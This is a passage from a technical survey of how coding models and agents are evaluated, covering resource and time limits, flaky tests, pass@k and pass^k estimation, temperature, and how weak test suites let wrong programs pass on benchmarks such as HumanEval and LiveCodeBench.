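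Teams also treat time-outs differently. *SpecPath* counts a time-out as a failure, whereas Buchanan and colleagues ran the tests on whatever the agent had produced by then, and about 12% of their timed-out runs passed.

### How machine resources change agents' scores

Anthropic found that its own scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system killed a container as soon as it exceeded its allowance, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system tolerated brief excesses. To measure the effect, the company ran one Claude model under six resource settings, with the same tasks and the same agent program, which is the software that lets a model run commands. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports these results:

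| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, with no leeway | 5.8% | Starting point |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the agent must also have been solving tasks in ways that the tighter limits ruled out. One task is to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing large data-analysis libraries, and under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics using only Python's standard library. The memory limit therefore helps determine which model scores higher.

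The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 tasks with ten attempts each, providing five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each container a set amount of memory and killing it only when it reaches a higher limit. It suggests a gap between the two that is wide enough to allow brief peaks in memory use but narrow enough that scores barely differ between them. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match.

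Anthropic's rigorous tests covered only its own models. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) covers several companies' models on the same benchmark, with five runs each, and compares results under the normal memory and time limits with results under no limits.

| Model | Score with limits | Score without limits | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1% | 80.7% | 5.6 |
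| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

Removing the limits put Opus 4.6 ahead of GPT-5.3. Each score has a margin of error of about ±4 points, so the order of these two models is uncertain both with and without the limits, but the large gains for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 are hard to explain by chance. Most of the improvement came from a few tasks that repeatedly timed out under the normal limits. Slow replies from a model's provider also count against the time limit, as do slow downloads when several tasks share one internet connection.

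Time limits can also distort comparisons between agent programs by making a slower one look less capable. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's agent program Codex than in Terminus-2, a simpler program that works with any model. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times the usual time, most of the gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

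No time limit is neutral, because users differ in how much they care about speed. Someone waiting for an answer cares about it, while someone who leaves an agent to work overnight may not. Where limits were too tight, Buchanan and colleagues raised them to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed. This leaves enough time for the reference solution, but another valid approach may need more. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers followed Anthropic's method of first running the tasks with plentiful resources, then choosing limits that left the scores unaffected. Every task now has a limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely reach, so scores on the new version depend more on whether an agent can finish the work and less on how quickly.

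### Changing dependencies and unstable tests

Storing the environment as a fixed image doesn't stop a task from downloading something that has changed. Buchanan and colleagues found that 12 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 had developed faults after release because packages, websites or other outside dependencies had changed. Such faults usually make correct work fail, but they can also let incorrect work pass. In one task, a broken build left the tests without the correct answer to compare against, so they accepted wrong output. After the task was repaired, its average pass rate fell from 53% to 37%.

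A team that writes its own grading software can introduce further faults. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes a home-made grader that failed the reference solutions ("gold patches") for 23 of 50 SWE-bench tasks. In seven of those 23 tasks, the testing tool had generated test names that did not match SWE-bench's list. A perfect model would have scored 54% on this set-up, so it is worth running the reference solutions before any model.

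Even that check can miss a problem. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) looked at SWE-Bench Pro tasks in Go, some of which download libraries during grading. Such tasks can be graded without a network by storing the libraries that the gold patch needs. The gold patch passed on all 11 tasks they tested this way. But of 15 other patches that the benchmark had previously accepted, six failed because they needed different libraries or versions, and all six passed once those were available. Ding and colleagues had picked tasks where they expected trouble, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is.

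*On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) defines a flaky test as one that both passes and fails when run repeatedly on the same code under the same conditions. Its result may depend on timing, thread order, or a network connection. Small chances of failure add up in a large test suite. If each of 120 tests fails at random once in 1,000 runs, a correct program fails the suite 1 − 0.999¹²⁰, or about 11%, of the time.

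Reading a flaky test is often not enough to find the cause of its flakiness. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) examined 86 flaky tests of complete applications and found a cause in the code and logs for only 42%. A practical approach is to run the suite several times. Every program should get the same number of runs, fixed in advance. Rerunning only the failures gives incorrect programs extra chances to pass and misses those that passed by chance the first time.

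Grading was very stable on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. Ding and colleagues regraded the patches behind 1,929 archived results six times each, three times with four processors and three with a quarter of one. Only two results varied between runs with the same resources, both from one task. For another 23, the new runs matched each other but not the archived result. Seven of these differences followed a change in the list of required tests, and nine came from tests that needed a web page the isolated containers couldn't reach. The last seven, all from one Django task, remain unexplained and did not recur on a second computer. Rebuilding the environment images changed 16 results, or 0.8%.

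The study suggests that most of the randomness in an agent's score comes from the agent's own work rather than from grading the finished patch. However, its tasks came from only three projects, and other benchmarks may be less stable.

### Estimating pass@k

A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes, averaged over tasks. Chen and colleagues estimated it by making n attempts at each task, with n larger than k, and calculating the fraction of all possible groups of k attempts that included at least one pass. They did this because making only k attempts and checking whether any passed gives a result that depends heavily on chance.

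Suppose that c of the n attempts passed. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts from n. A group contains no pass only if all its members come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) such groups. The share of groups with at least one pass is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If two of five attempts pass and k = 2, there are ten possible pairs of attempts. Three of those pairs contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.70.

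The formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which uses the observed pass rate c/n, can underestimate the score. In the example, it gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. It assumes that each attempt is put back before the next is drawn, so the same failure can be drawn twice. This overstates the probability of drawing a pair without a pass.

However, the gap between 0.70 and 0.64 doesn't by itself show which formula is better. For that, compare their averages over many repetitions of the experiment. Take a model that passes a certain task exactly half the time. Its true pass@2 is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. Five attempts can produce 32 equally likely sequences of passes and failures:

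| Passes in five attempts | Number of sequences | Estimate from groups | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average over all 32 | | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The estimate from groups is right on average, while the shortcut averages 0.05 too low. The shortcut's errors don't cancel because an unlucky sample lowers its result more than an equally lucky one raises it. One pass and four passes are equally likely here, and they miss the true rate by the same amount in opposite directions. But the shortcut gives 0.36 for one pass and 0.96 for four, which average only 0.66.

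The estimate from groups avoids this bias for any pass probability p. Each group consists of k independent attempts, so the chance that it contains no pass is (1 − p)^k. The expected fraction of groups with no pass is therefore also (1 − p)^k, even though the groups overlap.

For k = 2, the shortcut's average shortfall is p(1 − p)/n, which is the variance of the observed pass rate. The shortfall shrinks as n grows, so a team that makes 200 attempts would, on average, report a higher score than a team that makes five with the same model. Chen and colleagues found that for larger k, the shortfall remained even when n was more than five times k.

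The numbers of groups can be enormous. With 200 attempts and k = 100, C(n, k) has 59 digits. OpenAI's code avoids calculating these numbers by multiplying the terms 1 − k/i for every i from n − c + 1 to n, and subtracting the product from 1. In the example, i is 4 and 5, which gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70. The code doesn't report pass@k when there are fewer than k attempts, because no unbiased estimate exists.

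Calculating pass@k separately for each task before averaging is also important because tasks vary in difficulty. In 2021, Codex-12B scored 28.8% on HumanEval with one attempt per task, 46.8% with ten and 72.3% with 100. (The paper's abstract gives 70.2% for 100 attempts.) If every task had been equally hard, a 28.8% chance per attempt would have produced a score of about 97% with ten attempts. The actual score was less than half of that because Codex solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

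An estimate of zero doesn't mean that the model can't solve the task, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out. A model that solves a task in 13% of attempts will fail five attempts in a row about half the time.

### When every attempt has to pass

The same kind of counting gives the probability that all k attempts pass, which researchers write as pass^k:

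pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

In the example, only one of the ten pairs consists of two passes, so pass^2 is 0.10. The same five attempts give three scores, each suited to a different use. The pass rate of 0.40 is appropriate when someone will use the first answer as it is, the pass@2 of 0.70 when a user can try twice and tell which answer works, and the pass^2 of 0.10 when an agent has to do the same job repeatedly without supervision.

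These measures can differ widely. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding work beyond fixing reported bugs, models attempt each task three times. The share of tasks they solved at least once was two to three times the share they solved all three times.

Estimating pass^k reliably takes many attempts when k is large. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials, for which the estimated pass^8 is only 2.2%. One more success would have raised the estimate to 20%. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The estimator is right on average, but ten trials are too few for it to be reliable here.

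### Sampling temperature

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one at random. The temperature, T, controls how strongly the software favours the likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If there are two possible tokens, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, the first has a 99.9% chance of being picked at a temperature of 0.2 and an 85% chance at 0.8. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

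Low temperatures usually favour pass@1 because the model stays close to its most likely output, but 100 nearly identical attempts are little better than one. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Higher temperatures made individual programs less reliable but more varied, which helped pass@100 because only one of the 100 programs has to be correct. A model's pass@1 score at 0.8 may be lower than it would be at 0.2, so a fair comparison requires either the same temperature for every model or the same procedure for choosing it.

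Temperature is now one of several settings to report. Buchanan and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 in their simple agent program for most of the models whose temperature they list, but 0.6 for Kimi K2.6. For many models they also set the reasoning effort, which controls how much text the model generates to work through a problem before acting. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus showed in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, that setting the temperature to zero doesn't make an agent's score repeatable.

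### Choosing the correct attempt

Pass@k gives credit if any attempt passes the hidden tests, so using it assumes that someone can recognise the correct program. Chen and colleagues describe this as having an oracle that already knows the tests. The assumption roughly fits a programmer with a good test suite, but not someone who wants a single suggestion from an autocomplete tool.

Without tests, one can choose the program whose tokens the model gave the highest probability on average. Chen and colleagues tried this with Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions. Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval's tasks with one attempt. Choosing this way from 100 programs per task raised the rate to 44.5%. An oracle that always picks a correct program when there is one would have reached 77.5%.

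A few visible tests help much more. APPS problems usually include examples in their descriptions. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 programs per problem and picked from those that passed three such examples. On introductory problems, this raised Codex's score for a single submission from 4.1% to 22.8%, close to the 25.0% of problems that at least one of the 1,000 programs solved. Pass@k is therefore a reasonable guide to what a user can achieve when good tests are available, but much too optimistic otherwise.

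### Partial credit

The scores so far give no credit to a program that fails even one test. For APPS, Hendrycks and colleagues reported a score of this kind, which they call strict accuracy, and the average share of tests passed. They calculated that share for each problem and then averaged across problems, so a problem with two tests counts as much as one with 100.

| APPS level | GPT-Neo: tests passed | GPT-Neo: problems solved | GPT-2 1.5B: tests passed | GPT-2 1.5B: problems solved |
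|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 14.68% | 3.90% | 7.40% | 1.30% |
| Interview | 9.85% | 0.57% | 9.11% | 0.70% |
| Competition | 6.54% | 0.00% | 5.05% | 0.00% |
| All | 10.15% | 1.12% | 7.96% | 0.68% |

Hendrycks and colleagues included partial credit because strict accuracy could hide progress while models were weak. Neither model solved any of the competition problems, so strict accuracy could not distinguish them there. GPT-2 solved 21 of the 3,000 interview problems and the other model solved 17, but strict scores this close to zero provide little information.

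But the share of tests passed can be misleading too, because a program can pass some tests by luck. GPT-2 solved only about half as large a share of interview problems as of introductory ones, yet it passed a larger share of the tests on the interview problems. Chen and colleagues reported only strict accuracy when they ran Codex on APPS.

Partial credit works even worse for changes to existing projects, because most of the tests already pass before the change. In a SWE-bench task with one fail-to-pass test and 51 regression tests, an agent that does nothing passes 51 of the 52 tests and would score 98%. The share of tests passed is most useful for tracking one weak model during training, on a fixed set of tests that an empty or trivial program mostly fails.

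A more serious error occurs when an evaluation program puts the number of tests into the pass@k formula instead of the number of attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) shows that a single program that passes four of its ten tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.98, and one that passes two of five gets 1.00, although both programs failed their tasks. In the formula, n has to be the number of independent attempts at a task, and c the number that passed every test.

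## Writing enough tests for each task

A wrong program gets credit if none of a task's tests uses an input on which it fails. Suppose that a program fails on a fraction f of all valid inputs, and that the benchmark's builders choose each test input independently and at random. The program passes one test with probability 1 − f and survives t tests with probability

(1 − f)^t

HumanEval has about 8 tests per task, and HumanEval+, an extended version from 2023, averages 764. The table shows how often an incorrect program would pass every test.

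| Share of inputs on which the program fails | 8 tests | 100 tests | 764 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | almost never | almost never |
| 5% | 66% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 1% | 92% | 37% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 47% |

If a program fails on 5% of inputs, eight random tests have about a two-thirds chance of missing the bug, while 764 tests would almost certainly catch it. But if the program fails on only 0.1% of inputs, even 764 tests have a 47% chance of missing it. For a program that fails on a fraction f of inputs, a 95% chance of catching the bug takes about 3/f random tests, which is 60 in the first case and 3,000 in the second.

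Ordinary mistakes can be that rare. If a generator produces lists of 0 to 999 numbers, with every length equally likely, only one list in 1,000 is empty. A function that crashes on the empty list and works otherwise has an f of 0.1%. A builder who thinks of the empty list can catch the crash with one test, so rare cases need their own tests.

The formula also overstates how well large test suites catch wrong programs, because those programs differ in how often they fail. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,840 contest problems, with an average of 37 wrong submissions by human contestants for each. On 270 of the more recent problems, 20 randomly generated inputs per problem caught 77.8% of the wrong submissions. If every wrong submission had failed on the same share of inputs, that share would have been about 7%, and 50 inputs per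 problem would have caught 98% of them. In fact, 50 inputs caught 81.1%. Most of the submissions that passed the first 20 tests must have failed very rarely, or only on inputs that the generator never produced.

Ma and colleagues describe this as correlation between tests. If the average correlation is ρ, then n tests are worth only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.02, 764 tests are worth about 47 independent ones, and no suite is worth more than 50. The formula is an approximation, but the share of submissions caught did level off as it predicts.

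### A sorted list in the wrong order

HumanEval task 58 asks for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, reproduce an answer by ChatGPT that passes every HumanEval test for this task but is wrong. It sorts the common elements but then converts the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order in Python.

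The mistake is easy to miss because small numbers often come out in the right order. The standard version of Python arranges a very small set of whole numbers by their remainders after division by 8. HumanEval's tests include lists whose common elements are 2 and 3, or 2, 3 and 4, which come out sorted. When both lists are [6, 8, 1], 8 has a remainder of 0 and comes first, so the function returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

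Two lists that share several numbers between 1 and 100 would usually expose this failure. HumanEval's tests missed it because their numbers happened to come out in order, and more varied inputs would have caught it.

### How EvalPlus generates tests

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, which adds varied test inputs automatically, and used it to turn HumanEval into HumanEval+. The process starts from a few good inputs, called seeds. For each task, the researchers showed ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing test inputs, and asked for new ones that would be hard to handle. Three such prompts gave about 30 seeds per task. A language model can satisfy conditions that a random generator would almost never meet, such as that a text must be a palindrome, but it was too slow and expensive to produce inputs in large numbers.

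EvalPlus therefore generates more inputs from the seeds by type-aware mutation, which alters an input in ways that suit its data type. It picks an input from the pool at random and makes a small change. It can add or subtract 1 from a number, and it can remove, repeat or replace part of a text. In a list, it can remove or repeat an item, insert a new one, or alter one by the same rules. The altered input joins the pool and may be changed again, so [6, 8, 1] might become [6, 8, 8, 1] and later [6, 8, 8, 2]. EvalPlus also reuses pieces of data from earlier inputs, which makes the new ones more likely to be valid. The target for this step was 1,000 more inputs per task, with a time limit of one hour.

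Some altered inputs make no sense for the task. If a function should return the nth prime number, the description doesn't define the answer for n = −1, so two correct programs may behave differently. Liu and colleagues wrote input contracts for 83 of the 164 tasks. A contract is a short check, such as `assert n > 0`, and EvalPlus discards any input that fails it.

In the final step, called differential testing, EvalPlus runs the model's program and the reference solution on the same inputs and counts any difference in their outputs as a failure, apart from tiny rounding differences in fractions. It also replaces HumanEval's fixed time limit with a limit for each test of four times the reference solution's running time or 0.2 seconds, whichever is longer.

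Differential testing spares the builders from working out thousands of expected results. A language model could also produce those results quickly, but they would often be wrong. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) examined test suites in which models had written the expected results, and found that about seven in ten required incorrect behaviour. As a group, the suites accepted only 4% to 44% of correct solutions, depending on the model and benchmark. Discarding every suite that rejected known correct solutions solved most of the problem, but left far fewer suites.

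### Errors in the reference solutions

In differential testing, if the reference solution is wrong, a correct program fails and a program with the same mistake passes. Liu and colleagues therefore rewrote all 164 of HumanEval's reference solutions, then ran the old and new versions on the same inputs. They found defects in 18 of the originals, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on special cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow on inputs of reasonable size.

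Task 124 asks for a function that checks whether a date is valid. For months with 30 days, the original reference solution rejected a date if this condition was true:

```
month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the condition is true either when one of those months has a day below 1 or when any month has a day above 30. The function therefore rejected the 31st of every month, including December 31, 1999. Putting brackets around the last two comparisons fixes it. HumanEval's tests didn't reveal the error because none of them used a valid date on the 31st. EvalPlus included one, and if Liu and colleagues had kept the old reference, every correct program would have failed that test.

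Some problems may remain even with extra tests. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a study that used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, a version of MBPP with extra EvalPlus tests. The researchers excluded two of the 542 tasks because the tasks' reference solutions failed their own tests. The failures occurred in the study's own grading set-up, which may be at fault instead of the solutions.

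### What the extra tests did to the scores

Liu and colleagues ran 26 models on both versions of the benchmark. Each model generated one program per task at temperature zero, and most also generated 200 per task at each of four temperatures. The table shows the single-program scores of six models. The last two columns convert the percentages into numbers of tasks, assuming the HumanEval+ verdicts are correct.

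| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Accepted programs that were wrong | Wrong programs that HumanEval accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 20 of 145 | 20 of 39 (51%) |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 16 of 120 | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 14 of 120 | 14 of 58 (24%) |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 7 of 117 | 7 of 54 (13%) |
| CodeLlama-34B | 51.8% | 42.7% | 15 of 85 | 15 of 94 (16%) |
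| StarCoder | 34.1% | 29.3% | 8 of 56 | 8 of 116 (7%) |

Almost every score fell. The largest falls, relative to the original score, were 23.1% for single answers, 24.9% for pass@10 and 28.9% for pass@100. False accepts inflate the score more when k is high, because one wrong program that passes the tests is enough for the task to count as solved.

The last column shows that HumanEval's tests missed half of GPT-4's wrong programs but only 7% of StarCoder's. A weak model often writes programs that fail on almost any input, while a strong model's mistakes tend to involve special cases. A test suite that works well for today's models may therefore be too weak for later, stronger ones.

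Liu and colleagues also argue that weak tests had put some models in the wrong order. WizardCoder-CodeLlama tied with ChatGPT on HumanEval but led it by two tasks on HumanEval+. Phind-CodeLlama went from three tasks behind ChatGPT to six ahead. Two other reversals, between weaker models, depend on leads of a single task. Gaps this small may be due to chance. In the pass@1 scores from random sampling, all four pairs kept the same order on both benchmarks. The evidence that HumanEval exaggerated scores is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it misranked models.

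The same inflation appears on harder problems. In *OJBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 232 problems from Chinese and international programming contests, with an average of 31.8 official tests each. When they graded models with only some of the tests and then gradually added the rest, every model's score fell.

Better tests reject more incorrect programs, but they don't make the tasks harder. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) reports results for five recent models, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 24 HumanEval tasks with EvalPlus's tests. The models' first attempts failed only 3% to 12% of the time, so it is now hard to separate the strongest models with HumanEval+, as it is with HumanEval.

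### Judging a test suite

Running 764 tests for every program takes time, so Liu and colleagues looked for a smaller set that would catch nearly as many errors. They compared three measures for deciding which tests to keep.

Code coverage is the share of a program that the tests run. Statement coverage counts lines, while branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, so an `if` needs one test where its condition is true and another where it is false. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) describes statement coverage as relatively weak, because running a line once doesn't test everything the line might do. Liu and colleagues used branch coverage.

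Branch coverage can also miss simple faults. Take the loop from the odd-elements task again:

```
total = 0
for x in lst[::2]:
    if x % 2:
        total += x
return total
```

Testing the function on [5, 8, 6] runs every line. The condition is true for 5 and false for 6, so branch coverage is complete. Changing `total += x` to `total = x` makes the function return only the last odd element at an even index, instead of the sum of all such elements. It still correctly returns 5 for [5, 8, 6]. The list [5, 8, 7, 1] exposes the fault because the function returns 7 instead of 12, but this test adds no coverage.

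The faulty loop is a mutant, a copy of a correct program with a deliberate fault. Mutation testing creates many mutants by simple rules, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and counts how many fail at least one test. Unlike coverage, this shows whether any test would fail if a piece of code were wrong. But some mutants behave exactly like the original, so a mutant that passes every test doesn't prove that tests are missing. For example, changing `x % 2` to `x % 2 == 1` makes no difference for whole numbers in Python.

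The third measure was how many wrong programs from other models a test catches. When evaluating GPT-4, for example, Liu and colleagues chose tests that caught mistakes in the other models' programs, without using GPT-4's own programs to choose them.

For each measure, a greedy method repeatedly adds the test that contributes most until the selection does as well as the full suite on that measure. All the selections include HumanEval's original tests. The table shows how many false accepts each selection still caught, out of those that HumanEval+ had exposed.

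| How the tests were chosen | Tests per task | GPT-4 (20 false accepts) | ChatGPT (16) | StarCoder (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch coverage | 11 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Mutants | 11 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Other models' wrong programs | 14 | 16 | 13 | 8 |
| All three together | 16 | 17 | 13 | 8 |

Choosing tests that caught other models' wrong programs worked best by far. This selection had two or three more tests per task than the first two, but that is unlikely to explain the large gap. Models probably make similar mistakes on the same task, so a test that catches one model's program has a good chance of catching another's. Choosing tests by mutants worked better than choosing them by coverage for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, but no better for StarCoder.

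Liu and colleagues released the combined selection, with an average of 16.1 tests per task, as HumanEval+ Mini. It is 47 times smaller than the full version and gives similar scores. But it slightly favours the stronger models, because it accepted three wrong programs each from GPT-4 and ChatGPT that the full version rejects, and none from StarCoder. Tests chosen for the mistakes of 2023 models may also miss new kinds of mistakes, which is a reason to keep the full suite for final results.

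Work on ordinary software supports the preference for mutants over coverage. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), Inozemtseva and Holmes found that coverage was not strongly correlated with a suite's ability to find faults once they controlled for its size. Catching mutants does correlate with catching real faults. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a system that writes tests to catch particular mutants. Only 51% of its tests also increased coverage, so requiring an increase would have discarded about half of them.

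Language models can also write more challenging mutants than fixed rules do. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele (2026) showed five models the existing tests for HumanEval and MBPP tasks and had them introduce faults that those tests would miss. On HumanEval, 87.7% of the mutants passed all the original tests but failed EvalPlus's, as did 79.1% on MBPP. A model can thus easily find gaps in a small test suite, and each mutant that exposes a gap suggests a test to add. The percentages don't measure how often the original tests miss ordinary mistakes, because these mutants were designed to evade them.

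### Counting distinct mistakes

A large collection of wrong programs may contain only a few different mistakes. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, propose a way to count them and to limit the number of tests needed to catch them all. They make a table with a row for each wrong program and a column for each test, and enter 1 if the program fails the test and 0 if it passes. Their example has four of each:

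| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Program B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Programs B and C fail the same tests, so C adds no new pattern. The column for test 3 is the sum of the columns for tests 1 and 2, so it adds no new information either. In linear algebra, the rank of a table is the size of the largest set of columns in which no column can be made by adding or subtracting multiples of the others. Using rows instead of columns gives the same number. This table has rank 3, and the columns for tests 1, 2 and 4 are one such set.

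These three tests catch all four programs. In any such table, the chosen tests catch every program, because every column outside the chosen set is a combination of the columns in it. A program with zeros in all the chosen columns would therefore have zeros everywhere, which is impossible because every program in the table failed at least one test.

The rank is an upper limit on the number of tests needed, and fewer may be enough. In the example, test 3 catches A, B and C, and test 4 catches D, so two tests catch all four. A third test is useful for telling A's mistake from B's.

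Luo and colleagues used the method to build TC-Bench, a benchmark for systems that generate tests. They began with more than two million submissions from programming contests and training sites, then removed unsuitable problems and programs that failed more than 80% of the official tests. For each problem, they chose a number of wrong programs equal to the rank of its table, favouring programs that failed different tests. This left 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems, or about 11 per problem. Since this number equals the rank, about 11 well-chosen tests per problem would, on average, catch all of them. But finding those tests requires already having a large collection of wrong programs and a good test suite.

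How the wrong programs are selected greatly affects how good generated tests appear. On a sample of 100 problems, one method's tests caught nearly all the wrong programs in the full collection but only slightly more than half of those chosen by rank. The full collection contained many copies of common mistakes, so a method could score highly without finding the rare ones. Across all of TC-Bench, the best combination of model and method caught 63% of the wrong programs. The other 37% is not a typical false-accept rate, because Luo and colleagues had removed easy and repeated mistakes.

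The method can't show that a test suite is complete, because a wrong program that passes every official test doesn't appear in the table, so its mistake adds nothing to the rank. Such programs exist even on established contest sites. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) uses 1,046 submissions to the contest site Universal Online Judge that passed the standard tests but failed on inputs that users found later.

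### How many wrong programs still pass

LiveCodeBench is a widely used benchmark built from recent contest problems, with test inputs generated largely by language models. Ma and colleagues compared test suites on 101 of its problems. LiveCodeBench's own tests caught 78.85% of the known wrong submissions, so about 21% got through. The replacement tests that Ma and colleagues made caught 93.44% and missed 6.56%. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) cites this study for a LiveCodeBench false-positive rate of 6.5%, but that figure appears to describe the replacement tests.

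To make those tests, Ma and colleagues gave a language model ten correct human solutions to each problem, along with pairs of submissions in which a contestant had made a mistake and then corrected it. The model looked for conditions under which the wrong and corrected versions would behave differently, and wrote short programs to generate such inputs. A reference solution supplied the expected results. On the set of 270 problems, 50 tests aimed at rare cases in this way caught 90.6% of wrong submissions, compared with 81.1% for 50 random tests.

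EvalPlus's method caught only 71.1% on the same problems. Making small changes to existing inputs probably works better for short functions than for contest problems, where many programs fail only on very large or unusually structured inputs.

Even the improved tests caught every known wrong submission on only 30% of the 101 problems, compared with 20% for LiveCodeBench's tests. But people wrote all these submissions. Ma and colleagues found that models' mistakes are more alike than people's, and that tests built with models catch them more easily. The 21% may therefore be too high for programs written by models.

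The researchers also submitted model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests to LeetCode, an interview-practice site with its own hidden tests. LeetCode rejected 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of the programs for hard ones. These are shares of the programs LiveCodeBench had accepted, whereas the 21% is a share of wrong programs. If tests accept 21% of wrong programs, about one in eight accepted programs would be wrong for a model that is right on 60% of tasks, and about two thirds would be wrong for a model that is right on only 10%.

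Other studies have measured one share or the other. *AutoCode* (2025) presents a system that generates contest tests, and compares the system's verdicts with official ones. *HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure for APPS. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, the researchers inserted bugs into programs and had models repair them. LeetCode then checked 216 repairs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests.

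| Tests | Programs | Wrong programs accepted | Accepted programs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, from Ma and colleagues | Human submissions | 21% | |
| Replacement tests, from Ma and colleagues | Human submissions | 6.6% | |
| Generated tests, from *AutoCode* | Officially judged solutions | 1.3% | |
| LiveCodeBench, from Ma and colleagues | Model programs | | 20% (medium), 40% (hard) |
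| LiveCodeBench, from *Precise Debugging Benchmark* | Repairs by models | | 1.9% |
| Visible tests for HumanEval+ and MBPP+ tasks, from *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* | Model programs | | 11% |
| APPS, from He and colleagues | Programs that passed | | 60% |

The error rate among accepted programs varies across tests of self-contained programs. The 60% for APPS is close to the two thirds that Hendrycks and colleagues found among GPT-Neo's accepted answers to two-test problems, but a stronger model would probably have a lower rate. The rate for repairs is low partly because a repair starts from a program that is almost correct. The four repairs that LeetCode rejected had changed more unnecessary code on average than the others. Experts also read 100 accepted repairs and found no errors, although a true error rate of up to about 3% is consistent with that result.

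The system in *AutoCode* accepts few wrong solutions partly because it uses several kinds of input. It tries small inputs exhaustively and also generates random and extreme ones. The share of wrong solutions accepted rose from 1.3% to 1.7% without the exhaustive inputs, and to 1.6% without the random and extreme ones. The system also rejected 1.2% of officially correct solutions.

Adding a test to a suite can never make an incorrect program pass, but it can make a correct program fail if the test's input is invalid or its expected result is wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), researchers added generated tests to 257 programming problems, and on 134 of them, some solutions that had counted as correct began to fail. These failures alone don't show whether the tests or the solutions were wrong. On one problem, the new tests rejected 26 incorrect solutions that had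 previously passed, along with three that had been labeled correct. The researchers inspected the case and concluded that the old labels were wrong.

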